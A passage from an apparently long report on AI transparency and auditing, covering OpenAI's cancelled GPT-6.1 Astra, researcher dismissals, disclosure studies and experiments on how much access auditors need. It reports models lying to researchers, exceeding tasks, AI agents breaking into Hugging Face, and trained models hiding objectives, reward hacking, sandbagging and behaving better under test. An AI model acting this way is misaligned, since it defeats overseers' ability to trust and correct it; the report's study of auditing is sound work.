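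Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising that framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The extra monitoring suggests the company was willing to spend computing power on safety. But a company that rewrites its rules just as a model approaches their upper limit could be learning from experience or loosening the rules to accommodate the model. Outsiders would need to see the drafts and the internal discussion to tell which.

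### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that in those tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

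This is good evidence that bad test results can reach people who are able to stop a launch, and that those people sometimes do stop it. The decision was a setback for OpenAI, which had planned to launch the model in October and had expected it to be much better at working without human help. The setback was probably bearable, since GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old.

The public accounts don't show how the decision was made or what the directors knew. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it and the leadership may have agreed at once, or the two may have argued for weeks. One cancellation is also weak evidence of how often warnings succeed, because launches that go ahead over an objection, unlike cancelled ones, usually don't make headlines.

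OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor with the records of both Astra and GPT-6.1 could check whether Astra passed the tests GPT-6.1 had failed, or whether OpenAI had changed the tests. The auditor should also ask what happened to GPT-6.1, because a company can keep using a shelved model for its own research, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases.

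Company records may improve. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Directors could question such documents months before a launch date put pressure on everyone.

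### The three dismissals

Three days after the cancellation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, which accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

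The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

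OpenAI maintains that an investigation found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To find out, an investigator would need the policies in force at the time, any permission the researchers had to share material with METR, the messages, and records of how the company treated similar breaches in other departments. OpenAI holds most of this evidence, and an internal audit team independent of the managers involved could examine it and report to the board without making secrets public.

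SB 53 might not have helped the researchers. The law protects OpenAI's safety staff from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but not when they report it to METR, an evaluator OpenAI itself invited in, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

The researchers fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. Dent (2026) also reports this concern in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If the researchers are right, staff may put fewer doubts in writing. Later records would then contain fewer objections, and a director or auditor could easily mistake this for an improvement in safety.

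## Studies of published disclosures: what deployers and the public receive

Suppose a bank builds a loan assistant on a general-purpose model. The assistant reads applicants' payslips and bank statements, asks for missing documents, and drafts a recommendation for a loan officer to approve or reject. The EU AI Act generally treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a European bank will eventually have to document how the assistant works and how it could fail.

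The table lists seven facts the bank needs and where it might get them. The last column assumes that the bank is in the EU and that the developer has signed the Code of Practice, which lets firms that build on a model ask for more than the standard documentation. The American state laws do not give the bank this right.

| What the bank needs to know | System card and other public pages | Contract | Legal request |
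|---|---|---|---|
| How often instructions hidden in an uploaded document fool the model | Sometimes, for the developer's own test tasks | Unlikely | Probably, as a limitation of the model |
| Whether the model treats loan applicants differently by sex or ethnicity | General bias tests at best | Unlikely | Only if the developer has tested for it |
| Which version answers, and when it will change | Usually a change log | Yes, if the bank negotiates advance notice | Possibly |
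| Whether the developer keeps applicants' data or trains on it | A general policy | Yes | Rarely needed |
| Whether the model saw the test questions during training | Almost never | Unlikely | The developer may claim a trade secret |
| How often similar assistants have failed at other firms | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| How often the model misreads this bank's documents | No | No | No |

The bank has to run its own tests of the assistant to find out the last fact. For most of the others, it depends on what the developer chooses to publish, unless the bank is large enough to negotiate.

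### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these indicators, 34 concern how the company built the model, including its data and computing; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern its use after release.

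Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct the scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public sources |
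| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; researchers' search for the other six |

No 2026 edition appears to be out yet. The 17-point fall between 2024 and 2025 probably exaggerates the decline, because the 2025 edition replaced or altered all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. Fewer companies also wrote their own reports. Those that did scored about twice as high as the others, partly because a company can use its report to publish new information.

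Some of the decline is real, however. All six companies that were scored in every edition lost points between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not disclose its provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

Companies scored worst on the properties of their training data, with an average of 15%, followed by data on how people use their models (25%) and computing (26%). The average for risks was 32%. Data and computing were also among the weakest topics in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

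The bank would care more about some of the individual indicators. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. None adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the test questions, so a customer can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

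Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on the index, on average, as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, so a business that wants one of the most capable models will probably have to accept less information than IBM provides.

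A high score on the index doesn't show that a model is safe. A company earns the same point whether the test results it publishes are alarming or reassuring. The index also can't detect dishonest reporting, such as leaving out a failed safety test, because the company still earns its point for the tests it publishes.

Even published information can be hard to find. For the six companies that didn't write reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search alongside the researchers. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. A bank's purchasing department would presumably miss more than these specialists, who spent weeks on the search.

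### Published test results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

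For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. If the bank chooses one model over another because it scores three points higher in its developer's own tests, the difference may come from how each company ran the test. The study relies on databases that gather results from many sources, so some of the missing settings may have been published somewhere the databases didn't cover.

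Deployers also learn little about a finished agent from test results for the model it is built on. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy. Only four of their developers had disclosed any safety tests of the agent itself. If the bank bought a ready-made loan agent, it couldn't learn from the underlying model's system card what the agent might do with access to customer accounts.

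A bank could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the safety sections of these models' cards often include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no account of how it was tested or when it failed. The amount of safety language depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical features. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including labour conditions, and found a similar pattern. More than half of the scores were zero, and the main differences were between model families.

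Customers learn least about failures in other customers' deployments. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found that the leading ones had made significant progress in publishing information about how people use their models. But the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

### What a legal duty changed

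The training-data summary that the EU AI Act requires is a useful test of whether a legal duty improves public disclosure. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed 242 measures of a summary's quality, covering areas such as completeness and ease of access. When they searched in January 2026, five months after the duty took effect, they found only five summaries.

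AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 public summaries on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary and don't have one. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but the tracker now includes summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Some of the increase comes from newly released models, though the prospect of fines probably contributed too.

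Quality has improved much less. In August the average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness. The tracker gives the summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 a C and a D+, and the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+. Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, so a company can do well with the template.

The lab found that no company had named the websites it collected data from, although the template calls for them. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but didn't give the version. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. These grades reflect the needs of people who want to enforce their rights over the data, such as authors, and the bank would learn little about lending even from an excellent summary.

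### What safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks are meant more for regulators and the public than for a deployer such as a bank, but they determine which dangers a developer looks for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations and the reasoning behind the score.

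The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider would struggle to show that they had broken a promise. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

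These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, and companies might do more or less than they wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standard audit exists.

Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including a commitment to protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were keeping that commitment. In the 2025 index, which covered a different set of companies, eight of 13 disclosed such protections. Wan and colleagues say this was partly because the index led some companies to publish more.

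A promise can also disappear when a company revises its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments from one version of a framework to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, a danger threshold or how firmly the company had committed itself. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

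When companies published an account of their changes but no marked-up copy of the text, they did not clearly describe 64% of the material changes, including 30% that they did not mention at all. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies omitted or only vaguely described 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. In nine cases, a company replaced a file with altered text but kept the same web address or version label.

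An AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also don't prove that companies meant to hide anything. Early frameworks may have made promises that proved impractical, and announcement writers may find improvements more interesting.

Anyone who relies on a company's summary to detect value drift will miss many of the changes. California's SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material modification but not to list every changed commitment, so a company could justify the revision as a whole without mentioning a commitment it had dropped. Publishing a marked-up copy solves most of this problem. Anthropic has published one for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, and in the revision Zhu checked in full, the marked-up copy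 showed all five material changes.

### What builders ask for

In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) asked builders what they wanted to know, whereas the studies above start from lists that researchers or lawmakers drew up. The 13 interviewees were employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share a task, and used these systems in their own work.

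Several wanted a clearer account of a system's limits. One said companies list what a product can do but very rarely "all the things that it can't do". Others wanted to see the agents' inner workings to find bugs, and one wanted logs so developers and users could follow the agents' messages step by step. Another thought developers needed this much detail but ordinary users would trust a system more if they got a summary.

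The bank would need both kinds of information. If one agent misreads a payslip and another uses the wrong figure to recommend refusing the loan, an engineer needs the log to find the mistake. The loan officer needs to know beforehand if, for example, the assistant often misreads handwritten payslips. A developer's system card can't provide the log, because the bank's own system produces it.

All 13 worked for one company and had built tools for their own use. A bank's compliance staff, who must satisfy a regulator, would probably put more weight on evidence checked by an outsider.

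### What commercial certificates attest

Companies often ask suppliers for ISO/IEC 42001 certification or a SOC 2 report. Both can be useful, but neither provides much information about what a model can do.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. It requires policies, clear responsibilities, regular risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct problems. An outside certifier checks whether the organisation meets these requirements, but the organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The certificate therefore shows that a developer has a process for assessing risks, but the risks could still be high. The internal audits may cover only the management system, and their results need not go to the board.

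SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm on a company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Companies usually share the report with customers in confidence. The report would help the bank judge whether applicants' payslips are protected from theft, but not whether the model reads them correctly.

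Neither standard requires anyone to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, deceive its developer or break out of a test environment. A developer could therefore meet both standards even if its model guessed passwords on a login screen. Customers need the results of tests on the model itself to learn about such dangers, preferably with an outsider's assessment of those results.

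### Why developers withhold details

Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the index's 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantage. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't publicly disclose information on 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google gave more specific reasons for some of them. It said that details of its training data could help an attacker plant harmful examples in the data, that figures on computing could help a competitor copy its methods, and that the industry had no standard way to report environmental impact.

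Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may withhold risks because a published risk could become evidence in an injured customer's claim. Ten of the companies they contacted didn't take part. One said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies focused on business customers, although the three highest scorers all had that focus.

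The trade-secret argument is strongest for computing and model design. IBM disclosed everything the index covers about how it built its model, including a cost of about $10 million, but a developer that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by disclosing the same information. Security can also be a good reason to withhold information, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. Anthropic and Google both cite security when they withhold other facts, yet both disclose enough about their protections against theft to earn the index's point for that item.

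These reasons apply much less to the facts on the bank's list. A competitor could hardly copy a model from knowing what share of the test questions were in its training data, or how often attacks using hidden instructions succeed. These figures could embarrass the developer or lose it a sale, which may be why it keeps them private. A large bank could refuse to buy without them, but a small one would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

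## Experiments: how much access an auditor needs

An auditor can examine a model directly instead of relying on what its developer publishes. Developers often resist close examination, so it matters how much an auditor gains from it. Researchers have tried to measure the gain by running trial audits on models with known faults, which they usually planted themselves.

### What each kind of access allows

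A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The numbers each layer produces are the model's internal activity. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine every step of the calculation.

An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access can see everything inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for anything in between and "outside-the-box" for information about how the company built and tested the model. The table combines that paper's account with the one in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

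| Access | What it lets an auditor test | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often the model fails on the auditor's questions; whether known attacks work | Low, though outsiders have extracted some training data this way |
| Probabilities | The same, with fewer repeated questions; attacks guided by small changes in the probabilities | Clues to the model's size and design |
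| Internal activity | Whether the model processes lies differently from honest replies, or registers a user's politics | Reverse engineering |
| Weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities; the strongest automated attacks | Theft of the model |
| Training data | Planted examples, illegal material, and test questions that the model has already seen | Loss of valuable methods for choosing data |
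| Company documents | Whether published results match internal ones; how the company dealt with problems it found | Leaks about weak points in its safeguards |

An auditor can use the weights without taking a copy. The developer can keep them on its own servers and let the auditor run any test there, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The developer can also have auditors work on its premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's approximately 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites.

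Company documents can range from a yes-or-no statement to full test reports with transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. An auditor who gets only such a statement must trust the company.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a larger jump or when the decision to release depends on the result.

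### The argument over black-box access

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of leading models relied almost entirely on outputs, and some companies wanted that to continue. Google had told the EU in 2021 that methods such as testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code.

They object mainly that nobody can try every input. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, an auditor could ask a million questions without using that phrase. Outputs also come from the whole product, including its filters, so the auditor can't tell whether the model is safe or a filter is hiding its faults. A developer that learns the test questions could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

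White-box access allows stronger tests because an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would do most to make the model fail, instead of guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working them out on open models, whose internals they could inspect, and then trying them on the closed ones.

Access to a model's internal activity can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect examples in which it doesn't, but one with internal access can also check whether anything inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing does, the model can hardly treat them differently.

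Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs and has advantages of its own. An auditor can easily repeat the queries and use the same method on any kind of model, and the results show how the system would behave in practice. The results don't show this if the company gives the auditor a different model from the one it sells, or if the model behaves differently under test.

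Casper and colleagues surveyed the techniques that each kind of access makes possible. They did not measure how much more an auditor would find using these techniques, or whether an auditor could make up for poor access.

### Access, queries and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, set out to measure both. Published in November 2026, their study treats access as one of three resources. The others are data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make, and computing power. Their method has seven steps:

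1. Choose what the auditor should find out, such as whether a reply is a lie.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does.
3. Design a "probe", a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It takes the available information about the model and gives a verdict.
4. Decide which resources to vary, and by how much.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
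7. Draw "level curves" that connect combinations with the same score.

Let *ℓ* be the level of access, *n* the number of queries and *p* the number of adjustable values in the probe, a proxy for computing power. The best score from step 6 is *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*), and a level curve joins combinations with the same *P*, like a contour line on a map. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to more access and few queries, the auditor can substitute one for the other. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

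A better-designed probe might do better with the same resources, so *P* is a minimum. The method also requires full access and known answers. Researchers can therefore use it to advise on audit rules, but an auditor can't use it on a company that withholds access.

Goyal and colleagues applied the method to three tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
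| Question | How much do a model's predictions differ, on average, between two groups? | Does the response belong to the input that the auditor sent, or to another one? | Is a reply honest or a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
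| Values in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and compute | Access | Access, up to the first layer revealed |

For classifiers, which sort cases into groups such as loans to approve and loans to refuse, more queries cut the average error in estimates of the fairness gap by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smaller probes, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access usually cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. A regulator could therefore check a bank's approval rates for men and women by submitting many test applications, without seeing inside the model. Casper and colleagues would add that a model can pass such a statistical test and still reason in a biased way.

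In the task with manipulated responses, an auditor submits one loan application and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute responses with the opposite decision but similar confidence, so that they would look normal.

The score for this task is the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the model's decision, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. On average, adding the model's raw score for each case raised the probe's score by 0.08, adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, adding the middle layer hardly changed it, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. That last layer probably still contains information about which application the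 model actually processed. Going beyond about 100 queries per model made little difference.

This experiment assumes that the developer hands over genuine internal activity along with the false response. A developer willing to fake a response might fake the activity too, though the fake activity would have to be consistent across many layers.

### What one layer is worth

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether simple statements were true. Hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model normally judged that statement correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

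The table gives average scores for the largest probe, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. "One layer" means the text, the probabilities and the layer closest to the output that the auditor could see.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, with probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one layer | 3,000 transcripts, with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
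| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Suppose the developer of Mistral gives an auditor text and probabilities but no internal activity. With 3,000 transcripts, the auditor scores 0.883. With internal activity from one layer, the auditor would need only 180 transcripts to score 0.884, about 2,800 fewer. If it took a person one minute to label each transcript as honest or a lie, access to that layer would save about 47 hours of work.

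More computing power would not make up for not having access to the layer. With 3,000 transcripts and probabilities, a probe with 2,000 parameters scores 0.877 on Mistral, and one with 30,000 scores 0.883. Giving the larger probe the layer as well raises its score to 0.961.

A similar trade works on Gemma, where 3,000 transcripts with probabilities are about as good as 100 with one layer. On Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts with probabilities do worse than 100 with one layer. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore leave an auditor of Qwen with too little access. For most of the models, further layers added almost nothing, so an auditor would have gained little on this task from access to the whole model.

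A standard statistical method with no hidden layers of its own did about as well as the best probes in almost every case, so this task didn't need much compute. An audit that runs thousands of simulated work sessions with an AI agent would need far more.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. The Illinois law entitles an auditor to the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Experiments like these could help determine which materials are necessary, though only for the questions researchers have tested.

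### When more access did not help

For these scores, Goyal and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of lie. They also tried those probes on three other kinds. In the first, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denied knowing it. In the second, the model chose a wrong answer to such a question. In the third, it misdescribed its own character.

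With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. For wrong answers to dangerous questions, more access lowered the scores on two models to no better than guessing. Llama's score fell from 0.57 with text and probabilities to 0.49 with every layer, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47.

The likely reason is overfitting, in which a probe learns details of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere. The probabilities came as eight summary numbers, such as the average probability of the words in the reply, and these numbers may be similar for different kinds of lie. The internal activity contains much more detail, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to recognise that instruction rather than the lie itself. On Llama, the probe did best on the lies about character, where the instructions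 could also tell the model to lie.

More data had a similar effect. With every layer available, the average score on new kinds of lie was 0.70 with 300 transcripts and 0.67 with 3,000. The extra transcripts contained more of the same kind of lie, so they probably made the probe more specific to that kind.

More access helped on some of the new lies. On Qwen, the score for false denials of knowledge rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with full access. But when Goyal and colleagues compared only honest and false denials of knowledge, the score was 0.62. The probe may therefore have been partly separating "yes" from "I don't know". An auditor looking for secret loyalties would face the same difficulty, because nobody can train a probe on examples of a loyalty they don't know exists.

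### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden fault and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. This is closer to a real audit than scoring labelled transcripts, since the auditors have to work out what to look for.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by methods that its developers didn't want. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed.

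The game also introduced a method for questioning a model that has learned to keep a secret. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to hide something when it writes as the assistant may still reveal it when it writes as the user.

The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked without internal access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which matters because a company might agree to share only one of them.

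*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI, and Anthropic, reported a less encouraging result. A model sandbags when it scores below its real ability on a test, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Two of the five models in the main game were sandbagging, and the auditors had to find out which.

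The auditors, a team of three or four people, had the models' weights from the start. In the first round, they had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models further. Of the five models, they caught one of the two that were sandbagging, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as sandbagging. They recommended releasing only the sandbagging model they had missed.

In the second round, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They trained the sandbagging model they had missed on a single correct answer and identified it when its scores jumped. They also cleared one honest model but now doubted their correct verdict on the other sandbagging model, so they finished with two of the five right. Training on one correct answer reliably restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in scores didn't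 prove sandbagging.

In the first round, the auditors struggled mainly to judge which evidence to believe. A probe of internal activity correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but probes also raised false alarms about honest models with odd habits, and the team didn't trust them. The game had only one team of auditors, so it can't show how often such audits fail. Its designers also deliberately trained the models to underperform, so the game is a better guide to auditing a dishonest developer than to finding a fault that arises by accident.

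### AI agents as auditors

Skilled human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained every version not to confess to it. The behaviours included flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

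The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor who made ten accusations to get one right would soon lose credibility.

With an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only the audited model's outputs. It had a second AI model write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. No white-box tool, which uses access to the model's internals, did as well. With one that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered model often reported faults it didn't have.

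This seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, but the agent often used its tools badly. In some investigations, it could have the model continue plain text without a second model's help, but it never did so in two-thirds of them. When a tool picked up internal activity related to a model's cheating on programming tests, the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. A stronger agent, or a human expert, might get more from the same access. The best black-box tools also do things a customer can't do in a chat window, so an auditor would need the developer to allow them.

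The way the researchers had implanted the behaviour affected success as much as the choice of tool did. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat the chat window by more than about two percentage points. An audit method that does well on one set of implanted faults could therefore fail on real faults. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports that automated auditors can be sensitive to the context they are given.

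Using only the chat window, the agent reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery. Some kinds of value drift would presumably be just as visible. The agent rarely noticed the audited model's special treatment of Anthropic's researchers through chat alone. With a second model's help, it got the audited model to write users' messages, and some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some of the models.

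### From a trial to a company

Much of this evidence comes from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. It was the basis for AuditBench's main results and both of the sandbagging models, and it was one of the four models that Goyal and colleagues tested for lies. It is much less capable than today's frontier models. Implanted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow extra training leaves traces in a small part of the model. A fault that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be more spread out.

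An auditor who finds nothing in a real audit can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor because, unlike in a trial, there is no known answer to check against. A company could reduce this uncertainty by including a few models with planted faults in the audit without telling the auditor which they are. If the auditor missed most of the planted faults, a clean report on the real model would be weak evidence that it is sound.

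The researchers in these trials also wanted the auditors to have what they needed, but a company with a launch date may not. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though the Code of Practice now suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. During a longer evaluation, however, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the auditor examined.

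A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. More queries wouldn't help if the model recognised all of them as tests. The model's internal activity might show whether it recognised them, and logs would show how it behaves in real use.

None of these experiments measured how much company documents help an auditor, and only the game with the hidden objective gave a team training data. But an auditor would need company documents to catch a manager who left out a failed test, or to notice that a company had relaxed its standards. Researchers could test how much the documents help by creating a realistic set of company records, removing one bad result from the published version, and counting how many auditors notice the omission with and without the internal test log.

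## Evidence from other industries: when auditors tell the truth

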